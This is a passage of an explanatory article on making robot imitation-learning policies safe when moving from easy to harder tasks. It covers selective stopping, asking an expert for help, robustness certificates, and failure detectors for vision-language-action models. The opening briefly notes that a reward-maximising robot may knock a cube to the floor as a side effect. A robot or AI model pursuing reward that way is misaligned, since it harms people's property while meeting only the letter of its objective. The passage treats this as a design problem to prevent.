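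For the cube task, a reward of 1 for a cube at its spot is easy to program. But in variant C, the quickest way to earn that reward may be to knock the other cube onto the floor. Hermann and colleagues had a similar problem with a robot that had to put a block into a box, and they reduced the reward if the gripper or the block hit the box's edges. The engineer has to anticipate such side effects, including those that never came up in the easy task.

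## What would make the transfer safe

A policy that earns its full reward on the hard task may still be unsafe, depending on what "safe" means. Researchers use the word in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "safe"

In the weakest sense, the transfer is safe if the policy usually succeeds on the hard task. Suppose the cubes are made of glass, and a robot delivers 97 out of 100 on tables with blocked paths but pushes the other three over the edge. The robot meets this standard, but nothing limits the harm in the runs that fail.

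Limiting the worst harm a robot can do does not ensure that it completes its task. A robot with a weak motor, working on a table with a raised rim, may never break a cube, even if it spends all day pushing one cube into the other and delivers neither.

Another robot might stop when the demonstrations no longer determine the right action. It delivers nothing if every path is blocked, and it can still do harm if it lets go of a cube that is half over the edge.

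Finally, a robot can ask the expert for help early enough for the expert to take over. If the arm pushes a cube at 10 cm per second and a person needs two seconds to take over, the robot has to call while the cube is still at least 20 cm from the edge. Such a robot may be dangerous when nobody is there to answer, such as at night.

### Stopping when the rules disagree

In variant C, the candidate rules "go straight" and "take the free path" lead to different actions as soon as a cube blocks the way, so a robot that stores both can detect the disagreement. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee. The paper calls the problem selective imitation because the policy may stop partway through a run.

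The algorithm uses ordinary demonstrations from the easy setting and recordings of the same expert in the hard setting. The recordings show the situations but not the actions, as dashcam footage from a new city shows where good drivers went but not how they steered. The simplest version is for policies that don't act randomly:

1. Keep every policy that matches the expert's action in all the easy demonstrations. Pick any one of them as the base policy.
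2. Choose a small set of the other policies as validators, using the recordings from the hard setting. For any policy kept in step 1, some validator should nearly always disagree with the base policy at least as early as that policy does.
3. Let the base policy control the robot, but compare its action with the validators' actions at every step. Stop at the first disagreement.

If the expert's own rule is among the policies kept in step 1, the validators will nearly always stop the robot before it does anything the expert wouldn't have done.

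A few validators are enough, by a symmetry argument. If 19 validators and one challenger are drawn at random from the same pool, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy on any recording. The chance that the challenger disagrees before all 19 validators is therefore at most one in 20. A theorem from game theory then gives a way of choosing validators that works against every challenger, including the expert's unknown rule. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or the size of the pool.

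The guarantee is that the robot rarely stops in the easy setting, and that in the hard setting its expected cost before stopping is at most slightly higher than the expert's over the same part of the run. With n demonstrations and n recordings, both the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of the largest possible cost) shrink roughly as √(ln|Π|/n), where |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. Four times as much data therefore halves both. As in Foster and colleagues' theorem, the bound does not depend on the horizon if one network acts at every step and the total cost of a run has a fixed limit.

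This accounting leaves out whatever happens after the stop, such as the fall of a cube left half over the edge. Goel and colleagues therefore prove a second result for runs that the expert takes over and finishes. It bounds the extra cost of the whole run, so the robot can't often leave the expert with a hopeless situation. The result also covers policies that act randomly, for which the algorithm adds up small disagreements and stops the robot when the total passes a threshold.

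In exchange, there is no general limit on how often the robot stops in the hard setting. Goel and colleagues can bound this rate only if the two settings overlap. Apart from small error terms, the bound is the total variation distance (from 0 to 1) between the expert's runs in the two settings. Suppose the settings differ only in how common blocked paths are, and blocked paths are as common in each setting as clutter was in the earlier example. The distance is again 0.39, so the robot may stop in about 39% of hard runs. If every hard run has a blocked path and no easy run does, the distance is 1 and the robot may stop every time, which avoids harm from acting on the wrong rule but leaves the hard task undone.

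Somebody also has to do the hard task for the recordings, though nobody has to log the commands.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated spacecraft that learned to land in still air and then had to land in a side wind after a stronger initial push. They used 30 demonstrations, 30 recordings and three validators. As they raised the threshold, stops in still air quickly became rare, while stops in the wind declined much more slowly. They kept the computation manageable by sampling policies that roughly fitted the demonstrations and choosing the ones that disagreed most with the base policy on the recordings, but the guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut.

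### Asking the expert to act

A robot that asks for help can carry on with the hard task and learn from the answers. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner of this kind for a world that never restarts. Earlier theory, including that of DAgger, assumes a supply of fresh runs, but in their setting a broken cube stays broken. The learner works like this:

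1. List possible models of the expert and give each a starting weight. Update the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the expert acts.
2. Keep the leading models. A model stays if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the models ahead of it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
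4. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, let the expert choose the action.

Suppose the two cube rules start with equal weights. On an empty table, both give "forward" a probability of 98% and "aside" 2%. The lowest probabilities either rule gives to each action add up to 100%, so the robot never asks the expert. On a blocked path, the straight rule still gives "forward" 98% and "aside" 2%, but the free-path rule gives "forward" 2% and "aside" 98%. The lowest probabilities now add up to 4%, so the robot asks 96% of the time. Each time the expert answers by moving aside, the odds against the straight rule grow by a factor of 49. With α set to one in a million, four such answers eliminate the straight rule, and the robot then acts alone.

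Let w be the starting weight of the true model of the expert. With probability at least 1 − α/w, this model always stays among the leading ones. As long as it does, the robot never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the expert would. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that events that are extremely unlikely with the expert in control stay unlikely with the learner. They also show that questions become rarer over time. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t and |A| is the number of possible actions, then

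$$\text{expected value of}\ \sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

These bounds are far too loose for practical use. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays on the list with 99% probability, but the right-hand side is about 5 × 10¹⁵. A robot that makes ten decisions a second could ask about every decision for 15 million years without exceeding it. With the same numbers and 100 steps, the bound on unlikely events is useless unless the event's probability under the expert is below about 10 to the power of −1.6 million.

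The learner did much better in a small simulation, where it took over from a travel agent who recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. It had about half a million models to choose from, including the true one. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 questions, which was about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The main assumption is that the true model is on the list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings. If the list contains "go straight" but no rule for blocked paths, the models agree and the robot pushes one cube into the other without asking. The list could instead include every program that runs in time proportional to the length of its input, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. The learner is then computable in principle, but a program of 100 bits starts with a weight w of around 10⁻³⁰, and the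 bound on the number of questions grows with about the fourth power of 1/w.

The learner is also only as safe as its expert. If people gave easy demonstrations because they can't do the hard task, asking them about that task won't help much.

### Certificates for changes in the physics

Before switching on a robot, engineers would prefer to know how far it can go wrong. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) work towards certifying that limit. They point out that even a perfect copy of the expert faces a distribution shift if the real system has disturbances or differs from the engineer's equations.

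Their design has two layers. The upper layer is a cloned policy, trained with heavier penalties for errors that would grow as the system moves. The lower layer is an adaptive controller that adjusts the commands to keep the real system close to the motion the equations predict. The certificate is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the real and predicted distributions of the system's state. It comes from mathematical analysis, so it doesn't require test runs.

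In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If every cube ends up 1 cm from its predicted position, in the same direction, the distance is 1 cm. If 99 cubes out of 100 end up exactly as predicted and one lands a metre away, the distance is also 1 cm. A limit of 1 cm therefore bounds how often large errors occur, but still allows one run in a hundred to miss by a metre.

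The size of the permitted shift is therefore a distance between distributions of the same physical quantities, such as positions and speeds. The certificate can cover unknown forces, random disturbances and a different starting position, for example on a slightly tilted table. A second cube, however small, adds quantities that the equations don't contain, so the certificate doesn't apply to variants B and C.

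### Failure detectors for VLAs

There are usually no such equations for a VLA, and no manageable list of models to compare. Engineers instead train a small network to monitor the large one and raise an alarm. The motivation for *SAFE* (2025) is that VLAs succeed in about 80% to 90% of attempts on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones. The detector works in four steps:

1. Run the VLA on several tasks and label each whole run as a success or a failure.
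2. Record the numbers in the VLA's last layer at each step.
3. Train a network with one or two layers to turn these numbers into a failure score.
4. Set a threshold for each moment of a run, using the scores of successful runs. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds it.

The tests cover three VLAs in simulation. The next table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50%.

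| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VLA's confidence in its least certain output token | 56% | 62% |
| Distance from earlier successes and failures (Mahalanobis) | 80% | 67% |
| Distance from the most similar earlier runs (cosine) | 81% | 74% |
| *SAFE*, score with memory | 82% | 77% |
| *SAFE*, running total | 81% | 78% |

The confidence row averages two test set-ups, while the other rows average four. The vision-language-action (VLA) model's own confidence is a poor warning signal even on familiar tasks.

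Among newer detectors, *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no failed runs. It looks for unusual values in the last layer and for successive action chunks that contradict each other where they overlap. *FailureSpot* (2026) looks for the moment when a run starts to go wrong. People mark this moment in only 15% of the runs from the familiar tasks. *FailureSpot* trains on three long LIBERO tasks and tests on the other seven, which is a stricter test of transfer than *SAFE*'s split of seven familiar tasks and three new ones.

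### Failures without an alarm

The share of failures a detector catches depends on its threshold, so the area under the curve alone doesn't determine it. But if the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an area of 78% and a 10% false alarm rate catches about 42% of failures. Catching 90% at the same false alarm rate would take an area of about 96%.

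Suppose a robot makes 100 runs, 30 of which fail, and the detector raises a false alarm in 10% of the 70 successful runs. If it catches 90% of the failures, there are 27 correct alarms and 7 false ones. That leaves 66 runs without an alarm, 3 of which are silent failures. The table shows how this changes with a weaker detector or a harder task:

| Failed runs out of 100 | Failures caught | Alarms (false ones) | Runs without alarm | Silent failures |
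|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 34 (7) | 66 | 3, or 5% |
| 30 | 60% | 25 (7) | 75 | 12, or 16% |
| 30 | 42% | 20 (7) | 80 | 17, or 21% |
| 60 | 60% | 40 (4) | 60 | 24, or 40% |

The second and last rows use the same detector. On the harder task, 40% of the runs without an alarm are failures, compared with 16% on the easier task, because more runs fail. A person who has learned on easy tasks to trust the detector when it raises no alarm will therefore trust it too much on hard ones.

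An alarm can also come too late. In two real-robot examples from *SAFE*, it came after the robot had frozen or after the object had slipped from the gripper. An alarm at that point can still keep a failed run from being counted as a success, but it can't stop a glass cube from falling and breaking.

### Why a detector may not transfer

A detector trained on easy tasks faces the same task-induced shift as the policy it monitors. In one test in *SAFE*, the Mahalanobis detector's area under the curve fell from 88% on familiar tasks to 53% on new ones, which is little better than guessing. The two versions of the SAFE detector fell only from about 89% to between 80% and 85%.

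Recognising the type of failure seems to transfer even less well. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), one version of the detector identified the right type in 54% of cases on familiar real-robot tasks but only 22% on new ones. Always choosing the most common type would score 20%. The drop matters if the robot has to choose between trying again and calling a person.

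The threshold is another weak point. Conformal prediction, the method used to set it, guarantees that at most a chosen share of successful runs set off an alarm, but only if new successful runs come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. The guarantee also places no limit on missed failures, so a detector that never raises an alarm would satisfy it.

A longer task can break this condition even if nothing else changes. One version of *SAFE* adds a number between 0 and 1 to the score at every step, so in variant A, a faultless run of ten deliveries could reach about ten times the score of a single delivery. The easy runs also provide no thresholds for steps beyond their own length.

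Variant C is harder still, because the VLA may give a high probability to the wrong action. If it has learned the rule "go straight", it may give "forward" a probability of 99% even when the path is blocked. This probability measures only how clearly the learned rule favours an action, so it carries no information about the free-path rule. The movement may look as smooth as in a successful run until the cubes touch.

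### How engineers can respond

A detector can use an ensemble of separately trained policies, rather than a single network trained only on easy tasks, and raise an alarm when the policies disagree. But ordinary ensembles may not be diverse enough. If each of ten networks independently has a 90% chance of learning "go straight", there is a 35% chance that all ten learn it and agree on the wrong action. A better approach is to choose members that disagree on recordings of the hard task, as Goel and colleagues did in their simulation, but this still requires at least one candidate that moves aside.

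Engineers can also set the threshold on the hard task itself, for example by collecting 19 successful runs and using their highest score. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all 19 and triggering a false alarm. Collecting these runs takes about 63 supervised attempts at a 30% success rate, or 32 at 60%, far fewer than the number of demonstrations most policies need. Checking for missed failures takes more runs. A detector that catches all 20 failed runs in a test could still miss up to 14% of failures, at 95% confidence. *SAFECAST* (2026) takes a related approach, leaving the VLA unchanged and altering the data used to train and calibrate the detector.

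Limits on force and speed don't depend on what the policy has learned. The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so an arm moving at a quarter of the speed hits a person's hand with a sixteenth of the energy. Moving slowly also gives the expert more time, so at 5 cm per second the robot can wait to call for help until the cube is 10 cm from the edge instead of 20.

But engineers have to choose limits that match the possible harm. Even if the arm pushes a glass cube slowly off a 75 cm table, the cube hits the floor at almost 4 metres per second. A raised rim would keep it on the table, whichever rule the policy has learned.
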